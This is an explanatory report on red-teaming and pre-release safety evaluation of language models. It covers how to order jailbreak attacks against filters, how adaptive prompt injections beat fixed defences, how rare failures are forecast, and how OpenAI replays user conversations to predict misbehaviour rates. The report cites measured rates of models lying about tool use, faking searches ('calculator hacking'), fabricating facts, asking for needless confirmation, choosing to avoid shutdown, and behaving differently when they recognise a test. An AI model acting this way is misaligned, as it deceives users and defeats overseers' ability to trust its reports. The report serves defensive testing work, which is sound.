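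Asking GPT-4o for an order takes roughly 12,000 tokens per request, about as much text as the attacks on LlamaGuard used. Around 90% of that text is the same from one request to the next, so the provider can cache it and usually charges less for it.

### Learning a new order with Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each attack's success rate. In the scheduling study, attack $a$ starts with the distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha_a,\beta_a)$, where

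$$\alpha_a = \kappa p_a + \epsilon, \qquad \beta_a = \kappa(1-p_a)+\epsilon.$$

Here $p_a$ is the old success rate, $\kappa = 5$ sets how much the old record counts, and $\epsilon = 1$ leaves some chance for every attack. The distribution's mean is $\alpha_a/(\alpha_a+\beta_a)$. Before each request, the program draws one random number from every attack's distribution and tries the attacks in order of those numbers. It then adds 1 to $\alpha_a$ for each attack that worked and 1 to $\beta_a$ for each that failed, and leaves the distributions of untried attacks unchanged.

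Suppose one attack worked 80% of the time before the defence and another worked 30% of the time. Their distributions start at Beta(5, 2) and Beta(2.5, 4.5), with averages of 0.71 and 0.36. If the first attack now fails seven times in a row, its distribution becomes Beta(5, 9), which also has an average of 0.36, and the program will rank the two attacks first about equally often.

Because the draws are random, the program keeps trying attacks that have had few trials. Such an attack has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for the program to run it. A program that always ran the attack with the highest average could keep repeating the same few. It would then have the selective labels problem again, because it would have no results to show that a lower-ranked attack had become the best.

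The old record came from 50 requests but counts as only five trials, so new results can overturn it quickly. This wastes some attempts where the old record was right. Without any defence, the first attempt on Gemma succeeded 49.8% of the time under Thompson sampling and 59% under the old ranking. On DeepSeek, it succeeded 86.2% and 92% of the time. Thompson sampling did better on GPT-5.2, with 43.2% against 36%. The results also depend partly on luck, because the program learns from whichever requests come first. With LlamaGuard, its success rate after five attempts varied by seven percentage points across five orders of the same requests.

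When the researchers added no defence, old rankings worked much better than a random order. For DeepSeek, five attempts made in the old order succeeded on 99% of requests, compared with 83% in a random order. The figures were 90% and 74% for Gemma, and 77% and 19% for GPT-5.2.

Those gaps are probably not very precise, because the random baseline seems to be a single arbitrary order. On DeepSeek, its success rate rose from 15% after one attempt to 72% after three. Averaged over many random orders, the rate could at most have tripled, to 45%. As a second check, Thompson sampling did better with the old record than without it on all three models, by 3 to 14 points after five attempts.

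*Budgeted Attack Scheduling* reports results for the random order only on undefended models, so it doesn't show whether the stale ranking still beat a random one under LlamaGuard. A tester facing a new defence can reasonably start from the old ranking, as long as they revise it if the first results contradict it.

### Newer versions can be weaker in new places

Updating a model can change how attacks rank, just as adding a filter can. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models with the same 7,826 harmful requests and two kinds of attack. One is an automated search that adapts to the model's refusals. The other rewords each request once to make it more persuasive, without adapting. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

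| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and did worst overall. For ranking tests, the second row matters more than the last. Rewording worked 33 times on Fable 5, so a ranking based on that record would put rewording near the bottom, but it worked 597 times on Fable 5.1.

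Success rates on individual topics also changed. Cybersecurity attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 and about 1% or less on the two Fable models. The rate for criminal and economic requests rose from 1.7% on Fable 5 to 13.5% on Fable 5.1. Between the same two versions, the success rate of automated search on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

Some of the difference may come from the method. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which could have inflated Fable's rates, although a stronger attacker wouldn't explain the improvement on child safety. The ranking also depends on how many judges' votes are required. If one or two were enough, Opus 4.8 would be the weakest.

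Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, and Fable 5.1 gave none to 24%. Among the attempts that got an answer, the search succeeded at fairly similar rates, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Rewording still succeeded much more often on Fable 5.1 (9.5%) than on Fable 5 (0.7%), so Fable 5.1's weakness to rewording looks real.

Newer models do better in other comparisons, including *JailMeter*. *SoK* (2026) covers models released from 2023 to 2025. Two reasoning models from late in that period had the lowest average attack success rate, about 17%, though some attacks on them still worked more than half the time.

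*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single techniques that work more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for the latest Claude and GPT models it tested or for their predecessors, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. That fits Franco's results, because an attacker can get through on 8% of requests without one technique that works on most of them.

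Progress can also reverse and then resume. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the security of code written by successive models. In three families, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap between how often code works and how often it is secure first widened and then narrowed. A comparison of the oldest and newest versions would have shown only the narrowing. The widening appeared only with 50 samples per task, so a tester who runs each prompt once could miss it.

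Attacks are not always more dangerous than plain requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain harmful prompts to 18.65% on the same prompts with jailbreaks added. But on three systems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma 4 31B, the jailbreaks lowered the rate. A ranking that always put jailbreaks first would have been in the wrong order for those systems, at least on average.

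But the average can hide an attack that works very well. In the scheduling study, the top-ranked attack succeeded on 92% of requests to a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A tester needs results for each attack on each target, which a predicted susceptibility score for the whole model can't supply.

Comparisons between versions also need the same prompts, attacks and judge. In the MLCommons benchmark, the reported gap between plain and attacked prompts fell from 19.8 points in the previous release to 7.57 in the new one. Its developers warn against reading this as a safety gain, because the systems, prompts, attacks and judges all changed. Changing the judge alone can make a large difference. *JailMeter* tried eight existing ways of judging jailbreaks on the same 330 responses, and their accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%.

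### Attackers who study the defence

Attackers can respond to a particular tester, whereas published attacks and ordinary updates don't. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all data-mining methods assume that the process producing the data doesn't depend on the classifier. That is false in spam, fraud and intrusion detection, where a classifier can get worse quickly after release because people learn to defeat it.

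They treated the problem as a game. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, summarises it with a payoff for each side. The attacker's payoff is

$$U_A = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[u_A\big(C(A(x)),y\big) - W\big(x,A(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $A(x)$ is the attacker's altered version of input $x$, $C$ is the classifier, $u_A$ is what the attacker gains from the classifier's decision, and $W$ is the cost of the alteration. The attacker looks for a change that gets the input through and costs little. With a chatbot, $W$ is often tiny, since rewording a request takes seconds and an attacker can have another model do it.

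A failure predictor's scores come from prompts that people have already sent. If $x$ scores low because the model reliably refuses it, that score is weak evidence about $A(x)$, which the attacker chose because the model might not refuse it.

The attacker in this early game knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, found that assumption unrealistic. They also found it unnecessary, because an attacker can learn enough about some classifiers to build an attack. Keeping a test plan secret therefore gives only limited protection, because an attacker who sees which requests the model refuses can form a fair idea of what the developer tested.

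Attackers and defenders do not want exactly opposite things, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) accounts for this in its model of the attacker. For example, blocking an innocent customer hurts a company but may not benefit an attacker. A tester who assumes that attackers want whatever would hurt the company most may prepare for the wrong attacks.

Tests that let the attacker respond give very different results from tests that don't. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, and its attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. The paper doesn't rank the defences, because their developers had used different benchmarks.

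Much of this research concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares fixed injections with ones that change in response to the defence. Several defences that stopped the fixed injections were much weaker against the changing ones. A low attack success rate on fixed tests is also not always evidence that a defence works. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed injections worked only 0.3% of the time when there was no defence, so any defence would have looked excellent.

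In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases they had picked because the target was vulnerable to them, so this figure overestimates the rate across all cases. Even so, the defences had weaknesses that the fixed attacks missed.

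The same thing happens when the model improves. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks far better than its predecessor. When CAISI developed new attacks for the upgraded model, they succeeded much more often than the known ones. That model is now old, but it is still easy to make the mistake of relying on old attacks, because rerunning them takes much less work than developing new ones.

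### What randomising the plan can repair

In the earlier example, a tester who always runs the same top 1,000 prompts will miss the same 40 failures before every release, and an attacker who works out which prompts are tested will know to look for failures among the others.

An audit sample of 200 from the 9,000 skipped prompts gives each prompt a 2.2% chance of selection. Over ten releases, with a fresh sample each time, the chance that a given prompt is selected at least once rises to about 20%, so a failure confined to one prompt will probably go undetected for years. Broad weaknesses are much easier to catch. If a weakness affects 90 of the skipped prompts, a single sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

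Research on security inspections also covers how to choose the probabilities. Suppose an inspector can check one of two areas each day. An undetected attack gains the attacker 3 in area A and 2 in area B, and an attack in the inspected area gains nothing. The attacker knows the inspector's policy but must choose an area before learning which one will be inspected.

| Inspector's policy | Attacker's best choice | Attacker's expected gain |
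|---|---|---|
| Always check A | B | 2 |
| Check each half the time | A | 1.5 |
| Check A 60% of the time, B 40% | Either | 1.2 |

Always checking A, the more valuable area, is the worst of these policies, because it makes B completely safe to attack. An equal split is better. The best policy is to check A more often, just enough to make both areas equally unattractive to attack.

Simulations with more realistic data produced the same order. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) modelled a security team that can investigate only some of its network's alerts. The attacker knows the team's policy and past inspections, but not which alerts it is inspecting now. Following the alert system's built-in priorities did worst, spreading the budget evenly over alert types did significantly better, and a policy optimised by a learning algorithm against a strong attacker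 improved on the even split by 50%. The optimised policy was also fairly robust, as misjudging the attacker's budget made the results about 5% worse.

In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) did similar work on hospital staff who look at patient records without a good reason, using 28 days of access logs. Investigating the most harmful kinds of violation first tended to do very badly, because staff could predict it. Random orders alone did much worse than the optimised mix. Once the auditors could check 90 alerts a day, about a fifth of the total, the simulated attackers could not expect to gain from any violation under the optimised mix, so they stopped.

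These results apply fairly directly to a company that monitors live conversations and can close the accounts of people it catches, but much less well to tests before release. A hospital employee has to act before knowing whether anyone will check, whereas someone attacking a released model can try area A, then area B, and use whichever one the developer failed to fix. If failed attempts carry no penalty, choosing at random which area to test won't keep the attacker from finding the unfixed one. In the example above, an attacker who could try both areas would gain 2 if the inspector always checked A, and 2.5 on average if the inspector tossed a coin.

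The case for random tests before release is that they cover more over time. If fixes last, a developer who checks A before one release and B before the next will have repaired both, while one who always checks A never gets to B. Random selection gradually covers both without anyone having to know in advance where the gaps are.

The best probabilities also depend on what attackers want. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) notes that a well-designed random policy can still help a defender who announces it, but that there is very little information about how adversaries value different outcomes. If an attack in area B were really worth 4 to the attacker, the 60–40 policy would give the attacker 2.4, while an even split would give only 2. A tester with no good evidence about attackers' aims should stay close to an even split across the areas where a failure would be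 serious.

Sampling the pool can't find an attack that isn't in it. To find new attacks, the tester needs people or programs to attack the current version, with its current defences, and adapt to what it refuses. Their success rate shouldn't go into the estimate from the random sample, because it depends on how hard they tried. It makes more sense to report their effort, as *AI Security Leaderboard* does by estimating what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for each model. Where its testers found none, it gives the minimum that an attacker using the same methods would probably have to spend, though one with a better method might spend less.

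## Estimating how often a model will fail after release

Ranking prompts by how likely they are to cause a failure shows testers where to look, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how many failures to expect. If every prompt became a hundred times less likely to cause a failure, the ranking would stay the same, but the company's decision might change.

The company needs to estimate the rate of common and fairly minor failures. If users send a model 100 million messages a day and it gives an unsafe reply to one in 200,000, it gives 500 unsafe replies a day. Some failures are so serious that even a few would be unacceptable, and for those the company needs an upper bound, a rate that the true rate very probably doesn't exceed.

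Direct testing gives useful bounds only down to a certain failure rate. If $n$ random runs produce no failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, by the same rule of thumb as for an audit that finds nothing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. Lowering the limit to one in 10 million would take 30 million runs without a failure, and at 100 million messages a day, even that limit would allow ten failures daily.

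Prioritised tests give neither number directly, because the model fails more often on the prompts they cover than on the rest. A weighted audit sample corrects for this, but it still only estimates the failure rate for the pool, and users may send different prompts. Developers can estimate failures after release by extrapolating from the worst test results to a much larger number of prompts, or by replaying real conversations with the new model and counting its failures.

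### Extrapolating from the worst scores

A prompt that passes a test may still fail one time in a hundred or one time in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. They call a prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$, and convert it to a score:

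$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

with natural logarithms. A prompt that fails 1% of the time scores −1.53, and one that fails half the time scores 0.37.

Let $S(\tau)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\tau$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls in a nearly straight line at the top end:

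$$\log S(\tau) = a\tau + b.$$

The tester scores a random set of prompts and fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. With 1,000 prompts, the highest score goes with a share of 1/1,000, the second highest with 2/1,000, and so on. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, the tester sets $S$ to $1/n$ and solves for the score:

$$\hat{Q}(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

(Jones and colleagues print a minus sign before $b$, which is a slip.)

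Suppose the fit gives $a=-5$ and $b=-14.54$. The table shows the forecasts, with each score converted back to a probability.

| Number of prompts | Forecast score of the worst prompt | Chance that it fails on one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.07 | 5.5% |
| 100,000 | −0.61 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 31% |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failure from the worst one. Yet the forecast is that among a million such prompts, about one will fail on nearly a third of its runs. That rate is typical for the worst prompt, which could fail more often. When $n$ is large, the worst of $n$ prompts has a 63% chance of exceeding the true one-in-$n$ level, so even a perfect forecast of that level would often be too low for a given million prompts.

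The line also gives the share of prompts that fail more often than some threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 13 million would fail more than half the time. A third measure is the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ prompts runs once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance that a model fails at least once after release can be high even if no single prompt is likely to make it fail. If 10,000 prompts each have an independent 0.01% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

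Estimating such small probabilities by repetition takes very many runs, so in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues computed the probability that the model would write a specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers then used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on two Claude models and their base versions.

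They also had Claude write 100,000 system prompts and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any of them led the model to choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate was off by a factor of ten.

| What the forecast estimates | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
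|---|---|---|
| Failure chance of the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better than the bell curve throughout, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Its forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of those misses probably involve very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

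In a smaller experiment that was more relevant to release decisions, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 whole replies per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that marks useful instructions. Their forecasts of the worst request's chance of failure were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75% of them were right about whether that chance would exceed one half. The forecasts are therefore useful as warnings but too unreliable to clear a model for release.

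The longest extrapolations in these experiments covered about three powers of ten, and the test and deployment prompts always came from the same source. A company that goes from 1,000 test prompts to a billion messages would be extending the line over six powers of ten, with no evidence that it stays straight that far.

The tester also can't fit the line to a prioritised sample as if it were random. Suppose the top 1,000 of 10,000 prompts include all the worst ones. The highest score is then the worst of 10,000, and treating it as the worst of 1,000 raises the forecast for a million prompts from 31% to 48%. But a failure predictor could reduce the number of runs the method needs. Only the ten highest scores enter the fit, so the tester could run the prompts most likely to fail many times and the others only a few, as long as the fit still counts every prompt in the random sample. Jones and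 colleagues similarly suggest that the tester stop running a prompt once it is unlikely to be among the worst.

### When the forecast is too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, traced the errors in this forecast to their sources. One part of the error depends almost entirely on how many scores the tester fits and how much larger the deployment is than the test set. On average, it raises the forecast for nearly every combination of the two that a tester would choose, which fits the finding that only about a third of forecasts were too low. Another part comes from curvature. If the highest scores thin out faster than the line assumes, the forecast rises further above the true value, and if they thin out more slowly, the two errors partly cancel.

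Forecasts that are too high may delay a release needlessly, but they are safer than forecasts that are too low. A forecast can be dangerously low when the test set misses a rare kind of prompt on which the model often fails. Suppose one message in 10,000 is of a kind on which the model fails 90% of the time. A random test set of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the tester fits the line to ordinary prompts and forecasts, as before, that the model will fail 31% of the time on the worst prompt in a million. In fact, a million messages will include about 100 of the rare kind, and the model will fail on about 90 of them.

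The tester could not detect this problem from the ten highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum also looked at four scores on real conversations, including reply length and a toxicity rating, and found that the shape of the distribution's upper end varied greatly between scores and between sample sizes. A correction that works for one kind of failure may therefore be wrong for another.

They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. Each training step divides a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, fits the line to the small set and compares its forecasts with the worst scores in the large one. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the squared error,

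$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} w_j\left(\hat{Q}_j - Y_j\right)^2,$$

where $Y_j$ is the $j$-th worst score in the large set, $\hat{Q}_j$ is its forecast and $w_j$ is a weight. With nothing more than this, models often became predictable by getting worse on many prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any update that would raise a prompt's risk, and added a penalty to preserve the model's other abilities.

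They tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, with a password in its system prompt and an instruction never to reveal it. A few prompts contained text optimised to extract the password, so few that the small test set usually had none. On new passwords, the squared error of the forecast fell about 60-fold, so the error itself fell about eightfold. Ordinary training against leaks reduced the squared error less than 20-fold. Both methods cut leaks by about the same amount, but ordinary training changed the model's replies to normal conversations far more.

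In a second experiment, with a program that steers around traps on an 8×8 grid, ordinary training improved the forecast about as much as the new method did. The new method did better only after a further correction to the forecasts. In a brief check with three training runs, the improvement was smaller on an 8-billion-parameter model than on the small model.

In both main experiments, the final test used the same kinds of rare prompts as training, so the results don't show that the method helps with kinds of failure the developer hasn't thought of. The forecast is most likely to be too low for those failures. An outside auditor can't retrain the model and so couldn't use the method.

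### Replaying earlier conversations

Even with extrapolation, the test prompts may not resemble what users will send. OpenAI addresses this by taking the prompts from users. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces the method, called Deployment Simulation, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

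The tester draws a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the candidate model write the next reply. An automated search checks the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. The share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. If the company releases the model, it checks the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

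In the notation $P(x)P_v(y\mid x)$, the method takes $P(x)$ from the old model's users and measures $P_v(y\mid x)$ by running the new version. Concept drift therefore doesn't make the forecast wrong, because the failures come from the new model itself, but input shift still can.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using a tool.

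OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 across 60 forecasts, which covered 20 categories for each of three models. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 7 or 15. Some errors were around ten times larger than the median. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

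Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, and some of them were made after the release. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a second set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published figures use the second set, with two errors in the comparison data corrected afterwards.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, not from changes in what users asked. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any gap from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. If that environment had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the software that serves users, which they have since fixed.

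Tools pose a harder problem, because an agent's next step may depend on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, a second language model simulated the tools' responses. A judge model then tried to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases at first, and in 49.5% once the simulating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

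OpenAI has continued to apply the method to agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses internal coding sessions to forecast misaligned behaviour. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that this simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks and that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another advantage of replayed conversations over written tests is that models seldom recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the examples in each conventional test collection. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its failure rate on conventional tests will be lower than its failure rate after release.

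### Comparison with difficult prompts

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The collection covers nine kinds of forbidden content. Testing on these prompts is a form of prioritised testing, so the comparison shows how well such tests predict what happens after release.

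When a failure's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremist content, the gap narrows to 9 of 10 for the simulation and 7 of 10 for the Challenging Prompts. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, including those the Challenging Prompts don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

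The team converted results on the Challenging Prompts into a failure rate by fitting a line for each category, which related the test results of GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 to their real failure rates. The simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was more accurate than the fitted line's in six of the nine categories. The overall difference had a $p$-value of 0.047, but the $p$-value was 0.13 for the forecasts registered before the release, so the simulation's advantage isn't firmly established.

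Results on difficult prompts can be very misleading about the real failure rate. For help with non-violent crime, failures on the Challenging Prompts fell from 7.7% to zero between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the real rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. The estimate for GPT-5.4 based on the Challenging Prompts was 0.7, too low by a factor of 16, while the simulation's forecast was 12.0. Rerunning only the old failures after a patch is misleading in the same way.

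### How far the old failure rates carry over

The other simple forecast assumes that each failure will be as common in the new model as it was in the old one. This forecast requires no tests of the new model, yet it did surprisingly well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The table shows rates for some of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

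| Failure | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulation's forecast | Real rate (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 20 categories, the old rate and the simulation were each off by a median factor of about 1.5. The largest error was a factor of about 5 for the old rate and 21 for the simulation.

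The old rates predicted well where the real rate changed little. The simulation was closer in only three of the nine categories where the real rate moved by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the 11 where it moved more. Lying about tools became three times as common, which the old rate could not predict. Past failure rates therefore carried over well for just under half the categories in this one update between two closely related models.

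A tester can't sort the categories this way before the release, because the real changes aren't known yet, but the tester does know where the simulation forecasts a large change. The simulation's forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was closer to the real rate than the old rate was in only four of them. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason to investigate a failure, by reading the replies or checking the simulation, but on this evidence it isn't enough to establish what the rate will be.

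The simulation predicts the direction of a change better than the rate itself, partly because the direction comes from comparing two simulated rates, and some of their errors cancel. For harassment, it gave 37.6 for the old model and 36.5 for the new one, when the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. A tester can also use this cancellation to estimate the new model's rate, by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. For harassment this gives about 54, which is much closer to the real rate than the simulated 36.5. Across the nine categories of forbidden content, this correction would have reduced the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.25. But it's easy to find a correction that works after seeing the results, so this one needs testing on another release.

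### Older and public conversations

Even recent conversations become somewhat less useful for predicting failure rates as they age. Failure rates often varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and concluded that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

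Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that users had agreed to share. When the team replayed 100,000 of these, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

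That is a modest loss of accuracy from using conversations that are two to three years old, but it is an average, and some of the errors are large. Sheahan and Carroll ran the same kind of test on five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat has few conversations with agents. About two thirds of the sample have at most two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

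Auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to judge misaligned behaviour. Without it, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat therefore gives auditors a rough idea of which failures are common in ordinary chat. To audit agents, they would need a newer public collection that includes tool use.

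### Very rare failures and attackers who respond

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million conversations. If it did appear, the grader would still have to detect it, and a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would also produce about 100 false alarms.

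For new kinds of failure, the limit also depends on how well the automated search works. Williams and colleagues concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. Their conclusion assumes that the search finds every kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The only evidence of how sensitive the search is comes from GPT-5.1, where it would have found calculator hacking before release, but that failure was fairly common.

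Extrapolation can in principle estimate rates lower than these, but only for failures that come from the kinds of prompt in the test set. Another approach, which Williams and colleagues suggest, is to replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A failure predictor could help choose those conversations, but a failure that needs an ability or tool the old model lacked might not appear in any of them.

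Neither method accounts for attackers who adapt after the release. The requests that Jones and colleagues generated did not adapt to the model's refusals, and a replay contains only messages that people wrote to the old model. If the old model reliably refused a jailbreak, people will have stopped using it, so the replay will contain few examples even if the new model is vulnerable to it. Once someone discovers that it works on the new model, others will copy it. A jailbreak that rises from one message in a million to one in 10,000 causes a hundred times as many failures, even though the model responds to each prompt as it did in the simulation.

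The developer therefore has to test adaptive attacks separately and keep measuring after release. By running the same graders on live conversations every week, it could see when the real rate has moved away from the forecast, at least for failures common enough to appear in a week's sample.
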